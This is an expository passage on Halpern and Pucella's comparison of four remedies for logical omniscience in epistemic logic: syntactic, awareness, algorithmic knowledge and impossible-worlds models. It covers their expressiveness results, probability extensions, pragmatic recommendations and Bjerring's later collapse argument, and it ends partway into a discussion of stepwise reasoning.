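# Halpern and Pucella on logical omniscience in epistemic logic

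## What is logical omniscience, and which four remedies do Halpern and Pucella compare?

Epistemic logic studies knowledge and belief. Its standard models have a well-known defect called logical omniscience, which means that an agent in such a model knows all logical truths and all logical consequences of what she knows. Real agents know far less. For example, someone who has learned the rules of arithmetic may not know whether 2^24036583 − 1, a number of more than seven million digits, is prime. The rules imply that it is, and with enough time she could work this out, but she doesn't know it until she has done that or somebody has told her. In the standard model, she already knows it because it follows from other things she knows.

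The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka observed the problem in 1962, and logicians have since proposed many remedies. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella compare four of them in *Dealing with logical omniscience* (2011): the syntactic approach, awareness, algorithmic knowledge and impossible worlds. Halpern helped invent two of the four.

Logical omniscience is harmless for some purposes. An engineer analysing a network of processors may say that a processor "knows" a fact whenever its internal state rules out every situation in which the fact is false. She is describing the information the processor holds, without assuming that it computes anything. In their 1994 conference paper *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi call this implicit knowledge and contrast it with explicit knowledge, which an agent must be able to compute before she can act on it.

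In cryptography, an eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted message may have all the information about its content, and so know the content implicitly, but without the secret key she would need a great deal of computing power to extract it. A logic that treats her as omniscient cannot express the protection the cipher gives. In distributed computing, where several processors cooperate by exchanging messages, a designer might write that process A should stop sending a message once it knows that process B has received it. A message from a third process may already imply that B has it, but, as Halpern and colleagues point out, A would usually not try to detect this. It would keep sending until B's acknowledgement arrived, so by "knows" the designer means only that A has received the acknowledgement. The same problem arises in game theory when players differ in skill. An expert and a novice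 at blackjack who have seen the same cards have the same information, but they use very different algorithms to decide whether to draw another card, and a good enough card counter can turn the odds in her favour.

### The standard model

Halpern and Pucella work mostly with a single agent, which keeps the model small. It has three parts:

- W, the set of all possible worlds in the model, each of them a complete, logically consistent way things might be;
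- W', the set of worlds in W that the agent considers possible;
- a truth assignment, which fixes the basic sentences that are true at each world in W.

At every world "not", "and" and "if … then" obey their usual truth tables. Write Kp for "the agent knows p", where p may be any sentence, and p ⇒ q for "if p then q". The truth condition for knowledge is then:

*Kp is true at a world w if and only if p is true at every world in W'.*

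In this model, information eliminates possibilities. If an agent looks out of the window and sees that it is raining, she removes the dry worlds from W' and knows whatever is true in all the remaining worlds. With one agent, W' is the same whichever world is actual, but several agents would each need their own set of worlds, which could vary from one world to another.

This condition implies logical omniscience. Suppose that Kp and K(p ⇒ q) are both true, and let v be any world in W'.

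1. Since the agent knows p, p is true at v.
2. Since she knows p ⇒ q, p ⇒ q is true at v.
3. The world v obeys the truth tables, so q is true at v.
4. Nothing in the argument depended on which world in W' v was. So q is true at every world in W', and Kq is true.

This is closure under implication. The same argument works for any valid inference from any number of premises. Repeating it shows that an agent who knows the premises of a proof also knows its conclusion, even if the proof has a million steps. The agent also knows every tautology (a sentence that the truth tables make true whatever the facts), however long, because a tautology is true at every world in W and therefore at every world in W'. Two logically equivalent sentences are true at the same worlds, so the agent knows both or neither.

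The model also makes her perfectly introspective. Whether Kp is true depends only on W', so Kp has the same truth value at every world, including those in W'. An agent who knows p therefore knows that she knows it (Kp ⇒ KKp), and an agent who does not know p knows that she does not (¬Kp ⇒ K¬Kp, where ¬ means "not").

Logicians name versions of the model after the axioms that hold in them. In K45, the K stands for closure under implication, and the 4 and the 5 stand for the two introspection axioms. A K45 structure puts no condition on W', so W' may be empty. If it is, "p is true at every world in W'" holds for every p, because W' contains no world where p is false. The agent then "knows" everything, including the contradiction "p and not p". One may think of her as having information that rules out every way things could be.

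KD45 structures exclude this case by requiring at least one possible world in W'. The D stands for the resulting axiom, that the agent never knows a contradiction. She may still be wrong, since W' can leave out the actual world, so many philosophers would call this belief rather than knowledge. In S5 structures W' must contain every world in W, including the actual one, so whatever she knows is true (Kp ⇒ p). The four steps above hold in all three versions, so switching between them does not remove omniscience. The differences do determine which agents each remedy can describe.

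### Four definitions of knowledge

The derivation assumes that knowing p means p is true at every world in W', and that every world in W' obeys the laws of logic. Three of the remedies change this definition of knowledge. The impossible-worlds approach keeps the definition but allows worlds that violate the laws of logic.

The syntactic approach is the most direct. The modeller assigns each world w a set of sentences C(w), and Kp is true at w if and only if p is in C(w). The worlds in W' no longer affect what the agent knows. Since C(w) can be any set, it may contain one tautology and lack another, or contain both p and "not p". Rolf Eberle proposed a logic of this kind in 1974, as did Robert Moore and Gary Hendrix in 1979. Kurt Konolige gave the set some structure in his 1986 book *A Deduction Model of Belief*. His agent starts with a fixed set of sentences and adds whatever she can derive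 with her own rules of inference. Those rules never lead from truth to falsehood, but they may be too weak to derive every consequence.

The awareness approach keeps the standard condition for knowledge and adds a second one. It starts from the idea that nobody can have beliefs about a concept she is unaware of. Fagin and Halpern (1985) introduced it in a preliminary report, *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, which also contained a logic for an agent made up of several clusters of beliefs that may contradict each other. Fagin and Halpern (1987) gave the full account under the same title in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In an awareness structure, each world w has a set A(w) of sentences, and Kp is true at w if and only if p is true at every world in W' *and* p is in A(w). Truth throughout W' gives implicit knowledge, and the agent knows only the part of it that is in A(w).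 She can therefore fail to know something that is true throughout W', but she cannot know something that is false somewhere in it.

With algorithmic knowledge, the agent knows what she can compute. Halpern and colleagues give her an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and she knows p if and only if the answer for p is "Yes". The algorithm also takes the agent's local data as input, such as the messages a processor has received. Halpern and Pucella can leave this data out because their single agent's state never changes.

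It matters that the agent *has* the algorithm, and that takes more than the existence of some procedure with the right output. Take one program that always answers "Yes" and another that always answers "No". For any given sentence one of the two must be right about whether the agent knows it, and she could run either, yet this does not help her unless she can tell which one to trust. Halpern and colleagues therefore make the algorithm part of the agent's own state. They also allow it to make mistakes, in which case "knowledge" is again a generous word for belief. An algorithm that makes none is sound. In terms of W', a knowledge algorithm is sound if, for every sentence p,

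- the answer "Yes" implies that p is true at every world in W', and
- the answer "No" implies that p is false at some world in W'.

"No" means that the agent does not know p, which is weaker than saying that p is false. "?" means that she could not work out whether she knows p. Soundness restricts only the "Yes" and "No" answers, so an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound but useless. A sound algorithm that is also complete, meaning that it never returns "?", has to answer "Yes" to exactly those sentences that are true throughout W', and this makes the agent logically omniscient again. An agent with a sound algorithm therefore avoids omniscience only if the algorithm answers "?" to some questions.

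The impossible-worlds approach lets W' contain not only possible worlds from W but also worlds outside W that break the laws of logic. Each impossible world comes with an arbitrary set of sentences that count as true there. The set may contain p and q without containing "p and q", or it may contain both a sentence and its negation. As in the standard approach, Kp is true at w if and only if p is true at every world in W', including the impossible ones. The actual world always comes from W, so only the agent's picture of it can violate logic. In a KD45 structure of this kind, W' must contain at least one possible world. In an S5 structure, it must contain all of W and may also contain impossible worlds.

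Hintikka defended the idea in his 1975 paper "Impossible possible worlds vindicated". He proposed Veikko Rantala's urn models as candidates for such worlds. In an urn model, the stock of objects can change between draws, as if someone were tampering with an urn while a player took balls from it. A person who makes only a few draws may notice nothing odd. Rantala set out the general semantics of impossible worlds in 1982.

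### One agent in four models

Let n be a large number, p the proposition that its digits add up to a multiple of 3, and q the proposition that n is not prime. For any n above 3, p implies q. Suppose that the agent has added up the digits and remembers this rule, but has not yet concluded that n is not prime. She knows p and p ⇒ q, but does not know q. No standard model can represent her knowledge. Below, w is the actual world, where p and q are both true, and W contains only w.

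In a syntactic structure, the list C(w) = {p, p ⇒ q} is enough. Kp and K(p ⇒ q) are true because p and p ⇒ q are on the list, and Kq is false because q is not. The agent knows only the sentences listed, so she does not know that she knows p, since Kp is missing, and she does not know the conjunction of p with p ⇒ q. A modeller who wants her to know these things must add them to the list.

In the awareness structure, W' also contains only w. All three sentences are true there, so the agent knows all three implicitly, and the awareness set must exclude q, which gives A(w) = {p, p ⇒ q}. This works, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "awareness". The sentence q occurs inside p ⇒ q, and anyone who understands the rule about digit sums has the concept of a number's not being prime. If the modeller followed Fagin and Halpern's motivating idea strictly and made the agent aware of every sentence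 built from concepts she has, q would also be in A(w) and she would know it. To model an agent who doesn't know q, the modeller has to use the awareness set to record something else, such as the sentences she has worked out.

A knowledge algorithm yields the same state if it answers "Yes" to p, "Yes" to p ⇒ q and "?" to q. A program that looks up stored sentences and never combines them would behave this way. With W' = {w}, it is sound on all three questions. It would be unsound if it answered "No" to q, because "No" requires a world in W' where q is false. No such world can exist, since p and p ⇒ q are true at every world in W' and these worlds are all logically consistent. A sound algorithm that answers "Yes" to both premises can therefore answer only "Yes" or "?" to q.

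The last model adds an impossible world u, whose set of true sentences is {p, p ⇒ q}, so that W' = {w, u}. Both premises are true at w and u, so the agent knows them, but she does not know q because it is not true at u. In the derivation of closure, steps 1 and 2 hold at u, but step 3 fails because u does not obey the truth tables. W' still contains every world in W, so this is an S5 structure. As defined, u contains neither q nor its negation. The modeller can also add "not q" to the sentences true at u, in which case the agent considers it possible that n is prime, despite the digit sum and the rule.

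All four models agree on the same three facts about what the agent knows, but they differ considerably in why she is ignorant. In the awareness model, n is not prime in every world she considers possible, while in the impossible-worlds model she considers an alternative possible.

### The paper and its two questions

Halpern and Pucella released a preprint in February 2007. An eight-page conference version, *Dealing with logical omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007), followed in June at TARK, a conference on theoretical aspects of rationality and knowledge, in Brussels. The sixteen-page journal version appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2011 with the subtitle "Expressiveness and pragmatics", which the preprint also had.

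"Pragmatics" is the question of how to choose among the approaches when modeling a particular situation, and where the list, the awareness set, the algorithm or the impossible worlds should come from. Halpern and Pucella answer that the choice should depend on why the agent is not omniscient. The preprint's abstract includes this question, while the conference version's abstract covers only the other one, expressive power, which is the range of epistemic states that each class of models can represent. In 2007 there seemed to be little left to say about expressive power, because logicians already knew that each of the four approaches can represent every epistemic state. However, that result depends on allowing an agent who considers no world possible.

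## When can the four approaches describe the same agents, and when can they not?

Each of the four approaches can model an agent who knows the sentences in a set F and nothing else, at an actual world w where every sentence in a set G is true. F may be any finite set of sentences, however incoherent. G must be consistent, and its sentences may not mention knowledge, since "she knows q" in G would contradict an F that lacks q. This result is Theorem 3.1 of the paper. Halpern and Pucella credit it to the logician Heinrich Wansing (1990) and to *Reasoning about Knowledge*, a 1995 textbook by Halpern, Ronald Fagin, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi.

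In the proof, all four models have w as their only possible world, and the basic sentences take whatever truth values G requires there. The models differ only in W' and in where the modeller stores F.

| Approach | Worlds in W' | Where F goes |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | none | the list C(w) is F |
| Awareness | none | the awareness set A(w) is F |
| Algorithmic knowledge | none | the algorithm answers "Yes" to exactly the sentences in F |
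| Impossible worlds | one impossible world, u | the sentences true at u are exactly those in F |

The awareness model works because an agent with an empty W' implicitly knows everything, including contradictions, and the awareness set restricts this to F. In the last model, she considers only u possible, so she knows whatever is true at u. In effect, the modeller gives the same list of formulas in all four models. The list can be infinite, but the algorithmic model then requires an algorithm that can decide whether a formula is in F.

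Awareness and impossible worlds are also equivalent beyond this simple language. Sillari (2008), in *Quantified Logic of Awareness and Impossible Possible Worlds*, proved this for neighbourhood semantics, in which the model specifies directly, for each world, which sets of worlds count as propositions the agent knows. The proof covers logics with and without quantifiers such as "every" and "some".

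Since F is arbitrary, a suitable choice of F breaks any proposed law of knowledge:

- F = {p, p ⇒ q} breaks closure under implication, because q is missing.
- An empty F breaks the law that she knows all tautologies. It also breaks negative introspection: she does not know p, and does not know that she does not.
- F = {p} breaks positive introspection, because Kp is missing. If G contains "not p", it also breaks the law that whatever she knows is true.
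- F = {p and not p} breaks the law that she never knows a contradiction.

The name "K45 awareness structure" is therefore misleading, because neither the K axiom nor the two introspection axioms hold in all such structures. By Theorem 3.2, the only valid sentences are those that propositional logic already makes valid when each sentence of the form Kp is treated as a basic sentence. "She knows p or she does not know p" is valid, for example, because it has the form "A or not A". The proof starts with any assignment of truth values to the K-sentences and puts p into F whenever Kp is marked true. Theorem 3.1 then supplies a model.

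### Requiring one possible world

Two of the four models in the table depend on W' having no possible worlds. In the awareness model W' is empty, and in the impossible-worlds model it contains the impossible world u. Halpern and Pucella call impossible-worlds structures KD45⁻ if W' must be nonempty but may contain only impossible worlds. KD45 structures rule out both cases because their W' must include at least one possible world, which we can call v.

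Whatever the agent knows is true at every world in W', including v. Since v obeys the laws of logic, everything she knows must be consistent. She cannot know "p and not p", or know p and "not p" separately. Nor can she know a thousand sentences whose inconsistency can be shown only by a long proof, even if nobody has found the proof.

This excludes some ordinary people. Let n again be the large number, with p for "its digits add up to a multiple of 3" and q for "n is not prime". KD45 models of both kinds can represent an agent who knows p and p ⇒ q and has not yet concluded q. They cannot represent someone who believes p and p ⇒ q but is also convinced, after a slip in a calculation, that n is prime, because no possible world makes all three beliefs true. A KD45⁻ model with a single impossible world can represent her. So can a list or an algorithm, because W' doesn't affect what the agent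 knows in syntactic and algorithmic models. The algorithm must be unsound, though. A sound algorithm answers "Yes" only to sentences that are true throughout W', so if W' contains a possible world, the sentences the algorithm accepts are consistent too.

The requirement also restricts what she can know about her own knowledge. If Kp is true at v, then p is true at every world in W', including v. Whatever she knows at v is therefore true at v, even though the actual world may lie outside W' and her beliefs may be false there. So she cannot know both "I know p" and "not p", since both would have to be true at v.

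Halpern and Pucella capture all of this in one axiom, DC (for "downward closed", a property of the set of sentences true at v):

*If p₁, …, pₙ cannot all be true together, then the agent does not know all of them.*

Here, "cannot" means that one can refute the combination using propositional logic and the principle that whatever is known is true. By Theorem 3.5, propositional logic and DC form a complete set of laws for KD45 awareness structures. An agent in such a structure may be ignorant of any consequence of what she knows, but what she knows must be consistent, in the sense that it cannot be refuted in this way.

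### Knowing that one knows

DC also holds in KD45 impossible-worlds structures, but so do other laws that can fail in awareness structures. The clearest example is the law that an agent who knows that she knows p also knows p.

An awareness model for her has two possible worlds, w and v, and only v is in W'. In this model, p is true at v, A(v) contains only p, and A(w) contains only Kp.

1. At v, she is aware of p, and p is true throughout W'. So Kp is true at v.
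2. At w, she is aware of Kp, and by step 1 Kp is true throughout W'. So she knows at w that she knows p.
3. At w, she is not aware of p. So at w she does not know p.

No KD45 impossible-worlds model can represent an agent who knows that she knows p but does not know p. Suppose that at a possible world w she knows that she knows p. Then Kp is true at every world in W', including some possible world v. At a possible world, Kp is true exactly when p is true at every world in W', impossible ones included. Since Kp is true at v, p is true throughout W', so Kp is also true at w. Adding more impossible worlds to W' does not help, because the argument needs only one possible world in W'.

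The general law is the axiom KC:

*If p₁, …, pₙ together imply that the agent knows at least one of q₁, …, qₘ, then an agent who knows p₁, …, pₙ does know at least one of q₁, …, qₘ.*

"Imply" means the same as before, so the implication may use the principle that whatever is known is true. If Kp is the only premise and p the only q, we get the case above, where an agent who knows that she knows p also knows p. Likewise, if she knows that she either knows p or knows q, then she knows one of them. DC is the special case with no q's, where the premises imply something that cannot be true.

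As stated in the 2007 preprint, Theorem 3.5 also includes the claim that KC and propositional logic are a complete set of laws for KD45 impossible-worlds structures. This is not quite right, because KC does not yield the law that an agent who knows that she does *not* know p really does not know p. The law holds in these structures by the argument just given, with "not Kp" true at v, so that p fails somewhere in W'. KC misses it because it covers only conclusions of the form "she knows q", and also allowing conclusions of the form "she does not know q" repairs the axiom. The comparison still holds, and the missing law is a second difference between the approaches, since a KD45 awareness model can represent an agent who knows p and also knows that she does not know p. In such a model, p stays true at v, A(v) is empty, and A(w) contains p and "not Kp".

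In both examples the awareness set at v differs from the one at w, so the agent is wrong about what she is aware of. If the modeller requires the awareness set to be the same at every world, Kp has the same truth value at w and v, and the two kinds of KD45 structure can again represent exactly the same states of knowledge. The only extra agents that awareness structures can represent are therefore those who are mistaken about their own awareness, a rather special group that some modellers may want to include.

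In S5 structures the difference disappears without any condition on awareness. The actual world belongs to W', so whatever the agent knows is true, and "if she knows that she knows p, then she knows p" is an instance of this. Propositional logic and the law that whatever is known is true form a complete set of laws for S5 structures of both kinds (Theorem 3.5).

### Adding probability

So far a modeller could avoid the restrictions of KD45 by leaving W' empty. Adding probabilities removes this option, because a probability distribution needs at least one world. Awareness structures with probabilities must therefore be at least KD45, but impossible-worlds structures can still be KD45⁻, since all the probability can be on impossible worlds.

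The language, from a 1990 paper by Fagin, Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo, adds likelihood formulas, which are linear inequalities about the probabilities of sentences, with l(p) for the probability of p. Coefficients are whole numbers, so l(p) = 1/3 becomes the pair 3l(p) ≥ 1 and −3l(p) ≥ −1. A model gives the worlds in W' weights that add up to 1, and l(p) is the total weight of the worlds in W' where p is true. For simplicity, p itself may not mention knowledge or probability. Halpern and Pucella compare only awareness and impossible worlds in this setting, because the other two approaches use a list or an algorithm to determine what the agent knows, without worlds or weights.

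In an awareness structure, every world that carries weight is a possible world. The usual laws of probability therefore hold without exception:

- l(true) = 1, where "true" stands for any tautology;
- l(not p) = 1 − l(p);
- l(p and q) + l(p and not q) = l(p).

Equivalent sentences are true at the same worlds, so they have the same probability, however hard the equivalence is to prove. Theorem 4.1 gives complete sets of laws for KD45 and S5 awareness structures, and both sets include all of standard probability theory.

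The awareness set does not affect the value of l(p), only which statements *about* probability the agent knows. If p and q are equivalent, l(p) and l(q) are equal whatever she is aware of. She may fail to know that l(p) = l(q) because she is not aware of this equation, but she can never know that l(p) and l(q) differ.

Whether this is a defect depends on what l stands for. If l(p) is an objective probability, such as the chance that a die lands on six, equivalent sentences should have equal probabilities whether or not anyone has noticed the equivalence. If l(p) is the agent's own degree of confidence, the model makes her logically omniscient again. Suppose she is certain of the digit sum of n and of the rule, so that l(p) = 1 and l(p ⇒ q) = 1. All the weight then lies on possible worlds where both are true. Since q is also true in those worlds, l(q) = 1. She may not *know* that n is not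 prime, because she is not aware of q, yet the model gives her full confidence in it. The objective reading also has a problem in these simple models. The weights are the same whichever world is actual, so a KD45 agent who "knows" a likelihood formula is always right about it, whereas people are often wrong about objective chances.

With impossible worlds, she can be less than certain of q. Let W' contain the actual world w, where p, p ⇒ q and q are all true, and the impossible world u, where only p and p ⇒ q are true. If w has weight 0.7 and u has weight 0.3, then l(p) and l(p ⇒ q) are still 1, but l(q) is 0.7. She is certain of the premises but only fairly confident of the conclusion, which naturally describes someone who suspects that n is not prime but has not put the two facts together.

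The probabilities of a sentence and its negation no longer have to add up to 1 either. Suppose that W' contains three worlds:

- one with weight 0.5, where p is true and "not p" is not;
- one with weight 0.2, where "not p" is true and p is not;
- one with weight 0.3, where both are true.

Then l(p) = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and l(not p) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, for a total of 1.3. If neither sentence is true at the third world, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, for a total of 0.7. The weights of the worlds add up to 1 in both cases, so the totals differ from standard probability only because of which sentences count as true at the third world.

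Theorem 4.2 shows how far this goes. The only constraint on the probability of a single sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1, and apart from the ordinary arithmetic of inequalities, the probabilities of different sentences need have nothing to do with one another. The proof builds a suitable set of worlds in layers. Suppose that a modeller wants a tautology to have probability 0.2, p to have 0.5, and a contradiction to have 0.9, roughly the reverse of what logic requires. Four impossible worlds are enough:

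| Weight | Sentences true at the world |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | "p or not p", p, "p and not p" |
| 0.3 | p, "p and not p" |
| 0.4 | "p and not p" |
| 0.1 | none |

Each sentence is true in just enough layers to reach its target. The same method works for any finite set of sentences and any targets between 0 and 1. If the structure has to be KD45 or S5, the modeller adds the required possible worlds and gives them a weight of zero. But a model that can fit any set of probabilities doesn't predict which ones a real agent will have, so a useful model needs further constraints, for instance on how the probabilities change as the agent computes.

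Knowledge still constrains probability, but the preprint's axiom for this, KL, contains another slip. It requires only that l(p) be greater than 0 when the agent knows p. In the models, l(p) must then be 1, because p is true at every world in W' and these worlds have a total weight of 1. The axioms as printed allow an agent who knows p and gives it a probability of one half, although no model of either kind contains such an agent. The completeness claims in Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 therefore need the stronger axiom, with l(p) = 1. Probability 1 does not imply knowledge in either approach. In the awareness model of the digit sum, q has probability 1 and the agent does not know it. In an impossible-worlds model, she can fail to know a sentence with probability 1 because it is false only at a world with zero weight.

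None of these restrictions changes the computational difficulty of the logics much. Deciding whether some model makes a given sentence true is NP-complete for both kinds of KD45 structures and for all the classes with probabilities, as it is for propositional logic.

Thus, when both approaches must include a possible world, awareness allows more states of knowledge, but impossible worlds allow more assignments of probability. Mikaël Cozic had come close to the second point in *Impossible States at Work* (2005), which extended impossible-worlds models to probability, gave a complete set of axioms for them and used them in models of choice. Halpern and Pucella acknowledge that Cozic had observed, in a somewhat different formal setting, that impossible worlds seemed more expressive than awareness. The advantage of awareness also depends on requiring W' to contain a possible world. Without that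 requirement, a modeller can use impossible worlds to describe the person who accepts the digit sum and the rule, still believes that n is prime, and has degrees of confidence about everything else. She cannot do this with awareness, because some probability must be assigned to a possible world, where the three beliefs cannot all be true.

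## Which approach fits which source of ignorance?

When several approaches can represent the same agent, Halpern and Pucella choose between them by asking why she is ignorant. They recommend awareness if she lacks a concept, and impossible worlds if she has built a faulty picture of the situation. If she lacks the time or computing power to work out an answer, the choice depends on whether the modeller knows her algorithm. They argue for these choices mainly by example.

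### Missing concepts

In Halpern and Pucella's example, someone thinking about the possible outcomes of an attack on Iraq may be unable to contemplate some of them. She has no view of those outcomes, not even that they are unlikely, so she cannot know that they will happen or that they won't.

An awareness structure works well for an agent who lacks certain concepts if she is aware of exactly the sentences built from a set of basic sentences, which the modeller chooses. If r describes an outcome she has no concept of, she is unaware of r, of "not r" and of "r or not r", so she does not know even that tautology. Building this model takes little more work than building a standard one, since the modeller adds only a list of basic sentences. According to Halpern and Pucella, all the standard economic models of unawareness are essentially of this kind. However, as the digit-sum example showed,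 such an agent is still omniscient about everything she has concepts for.

The model also shows the situation as the modeller sees it. It contains worlds where r is true or false, but the agent, who has no concept of r, cannot contemplate either kind. Impossible worlds can represent her view more closely. In every world she considers possible, the modeller leaves out both r and "not r", and includes exactly one of p and "not p" for each sentence p the agent is aware of. Since a possible world must include either r or "not r", all of these worlds are impossible. Modelling a single missing concept this way therefore requires a KD45⁻ structure.

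An algorithm can also model ignorance that comes from lack of awareness. Given a sentence, it first checks whether the agent is aware of every basic sentence in it, and then whether it is true in every world the agent considers possible (W'). The syntactic approach is less helpful, because the modeller has to know everything the agent knows before she can list it.

### Limited computation

Security researchers usually analyse a protocol by assuming an adversary with fixed abilities. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao gave the standard description in 1983. Their adversary can split a message into its parts, decrypt it if she has the right key, and build new messages by joining or encrypting ones she already has. She cannot break the encryption without the key.

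Halpern and Pucella turn this description into a knowledge algorithm. Asked whether the adversary has a message m, it searches for a way to extract m from her initial keys and the messages she has intercepted. Suppose that Eve starts with the key k₁ and intercepts three messages:

- the key k₂ joined to the word "Tuesday", encrypted with k₁;
- the word "noon", encrypted with k₂;
- the word "bridge", encrypted with k₃.

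The search runs as follows.

1. Decrypting the first message with k₁ yields k₂ joined to "Tuesday".
2. Splitting this yields k₂ and "Tuesday".
3. Decrypting the second message with k₂ yields "noon".
4. Nothing she has contains k₃, so the third message stays closed and the search ends.

The algorithm answers "Yes" for "Tuesday" and "noon", but not for "bridge". Eve has a message that contains "bridge" but doesn't know that she has the word.

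Konolige's deduction model is a special case of algorithmic knowledge, since applying its rules of inference is an algorithm. Other algorithms are hard to write as inference rules. Piotr Berman, Juan Garay and Kenneth Perry implicitly used such an algorithm in 1989 when they studied Byzantine agreement, the problem of coordinating the working processors in a system where others fail. Their processors know only what follows from certain limited tests.

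Often the modeller doesn't know which algorithm an agent uses. Suppose Alice wonders whether Eve has decrypted a message, but has no idea how Eve attacks ciphers. If Eve might be using only a few methods, Alice could assign her a different algorithm in different worlds. Otherwise Halpern and Pucella recommend an awareness or syntactic structure. In an awareness structure, Eve is aware of the message's content in some worlds and unaware of it in others. If Alice assigns the first group a total probability of 0.1, that is the probability that Eve has read the message, and Alice can plan with it without knowing how Eve breaks codes. But the structure doesn't determine what that probability should be, or how Alice should revise it if Eve buys a faster computer.

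As in the proof of Theorem 3.1, a single impossible world can reproduce the output of any algorithm, even an unsound one that accepts both p and "not p". But this only translates an algorithm the modeller already has, so the modeller still has to get it from somewhere else.

### A mistaken picture of the situation

Suppose Alice does not know whether a number n is prime. Halpern and Pucella find it natural to say that she considers two worlds possible, one where n is prime and one where it is not. One of these worlds is impossible, because arithmetic determines whether n is prime.

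The other approaches describe her less well. If n is in fact prime, an awareness model needs only one world, where n is prime and Alice is not aware that it is, so the model can leave out any alternative in which n is composite. Algorithmic knowledge would require a specific algorithm, so "Alice knows that n is prime" would mean that a particular test has returned that result.

Halpern and Pucella concede that Alice's ignorance of whether n is prime is also computational, since she could find the answer with enough time. The sources of ignorance therefore overlap, and the choice of model must also depend on what the modeller wants to predict. A modeller needs alternatives that can be weighted to predict how Alice would bet on whether n is prime, but needs an algorithm to predict how long she would take to find out.

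A modeller who uses impossible worlds has to decide which ones to include. For example, 221 is 13 × 17, so if multiplication works normally in a world where 221 is "prime", that world also contains two numbers whose product is 221. Anyone who understood multiplication and looked closely would notice the contradiction. Halpern and Pucella's solution is that people do not look closely. People describe worlds in general terms rather than listing them one by one, and the description may let in impossible worlds.

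An implicit structure (S, T, C) makes this precise:

- S is the set of worlds that fit the description;
- T is a simple test that accepts or rejects each world in S;
- C gives each world in S the set of sentences that are true there, which may be inconsistent.

W' is the set of worlds that pass the test T, and W is the set of worlds whose sentences are consistent. If an impossible world passes T, the agent has not yet recognised it as impossible.

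Suppose Alice cares about 91, 97 and 221, and her description is that each either is or is not prime. S then contains 2³ = 8 worlds. Since 91 is 7 × 13 and 221 is 13 × 17, the only arithmetically possible world is the one where 97 is prime and the other two are not. Before Alice calculates anything, T accepts all eight worlds. She then divides 97 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and finds no factor, which is enough because the next prime, 11, has a square greater than 97. T now rejects the worlds where 97 is not prime, and four remain. Dividing 91 by 7 leaves two, and dividing 221 by 13 leaves only the arithmetically possible one. Twenty numbers would give more than a million worlds at the start, but the description would be no more complicated.

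T can also be wrong. If Alice mistakenly concludes that 97 is composite, the test rules out the only possible world and leaves her with four impossible ones.

### Which worlds count as impossible?

The preprint's definition does not quite fit this example. It puts a world w in W if C(w), the set of propositional sentences true under w's truth assignment, is consistent. In propositional logic, "91 is prime", "97 is prime" and "221 is prime" are three unrelated basic sentences, so every combination of truth values is consistent. All eight worlds would therefore count as possible, and Alice would be an ordinary omniscient agent who lacked information about three independent facts. The definition gives the intended result only if it requires consistency with arithmetic. W then contains one world, and the other seven are impossible.

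Halpern and Pucella's other example works as defined. A database contains two rules about who may play sports:

- if a person is a student and female, she is permitted to play;
- if a person is on the faculty and female, she is not permitted to play.

A user imagines every combination of "student", "faculty" and "female" for one person, and adds to each the conclusions of the rules that apply. This again gives eight worlds. In the world where all three descriptions are true, both rules apply, so playing is both permitted and not permitted. Propositional logic is enough to show this world is impossible, but a user who never checks the combination will not notice the conflict.

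Even with the repair, the primality model removes only part of Alice's omniscience. All eight worlds obey the truth tables, including the seven that violate arithmetic, so she knows every tautology about the three numbers and every propositional consequence of what she knows. Halpern and Pucella also find it reasonable to assume that Alice knows that she does not know whether n is prime, but the model does not give her this knowledge. C contains no sentences about knowledge, so "Alice does not know that 221 is prime" is not true at the impossible worlds, and she cannot know it unless the modeller adds it there.

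### Do obvious steps lead back to omniscience?

Halpern and Pucella want T to reject "clearly impossible" worlds. A modest test might establish that 3 is prime but not that 2^24036583 − 1 is. They hope to describe someone who is competent at logic but not omniscient, and so notices obvious contradictions but misses subtle ones.

Such a middle position may not exist, because an agent who always knows what follows in one more obvious step knows the conclusion of every proof. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013), Jens Christian Bjerring proved that the same difficulty arises for impossible worlds if they are complete, meaning that they contain at least one of each sentence and its negation.

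Bjerring calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of a rule of inference exposes a contradiction. The set {p, p ⇒ q, not q} is an example, since q follows from p and p ⇒ q in one step. An inconsistent set is subtly inconsistent if exposing a contradiction takes more than one step. The set {p, q, p ⇒ (q ⇒ r), not r} needs two steps, one to reach q ⇒ r and another to reach r.

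Now try to build a complete world around this second set. It must contain either q ⇒ r or its negation.

- If it contains q ⇒ r, then q, q ⇒ r and "not r" are blatantly inconsistent.
- If it contains "not (q ⇒ r)", then p, p ⇒ (q ⇒ r) and "not (q ⇒ r)" are blatantly inconsistent.

The general proof uses the fact that a complete world is logically possible if it never contains both a sentence and its negation, and if each of its conditionals obeys the truth table. Every impossible complete world therefore breaks at least one of these conditions, and a single step of reasoning is enough to show it. So excluding all blatantly impossible worlds excludes all impossible worlds, which makes the agent omniscient again. If the modeller admits them, there is no guarantee that the agent can draw even the simplest conclusion.

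Bjerring's theorem is about propositional logic, although he expects similar results for stronger logics. The primality example shows how the problem would arise in arithmetic. Alice's worlds pass a simple test because they specify only whether three numbers are prime, not how multiplication works. If they also specified every line of the calculation 13 × 17 = 130 + 91 = 221, a world where 221 was prime would have to contain an elementary error, and a test for such errors would rule it out. Implicit structures thus avoid the collapse by describing worlds in little detail.

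This is close to the solution Bjerring considers most promising, which allows partial worlds that leave some sentences undecided. That solution has to specify how partial the worlds may be. A world where "p and q" is true and everything else is undecided does not even settle whether p is true, and a competent reasoner should not take it seriously. Another option is to make impossible worlds obey a weaker logic. *In Between Impossible Worlds* (2024) associates this view with an Australasian tradition and contrasts it with a more liberal North American one that admits worlds where no logic holds. But if all of an agent's worlds obey a weaker logic, she knows everything that follows in that logic from what she knows, so she is still omniscient by its standards.

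### Reasoning as a sequence of steps

A different reply denies that a competent agent must already know the obvious consequences of what she knows. Suppose someone knows that it is snowing and that it is cold whenever it snows. Mattias Skipper Rasmussen, who uses this example, holds that a real agent's knowledge need not be closed under any rule of inference except the trivial one from p to p. On this view, she may not yet know that it is cold, but we can still expect her to reason, and to reach that conclusion if she takes the step.

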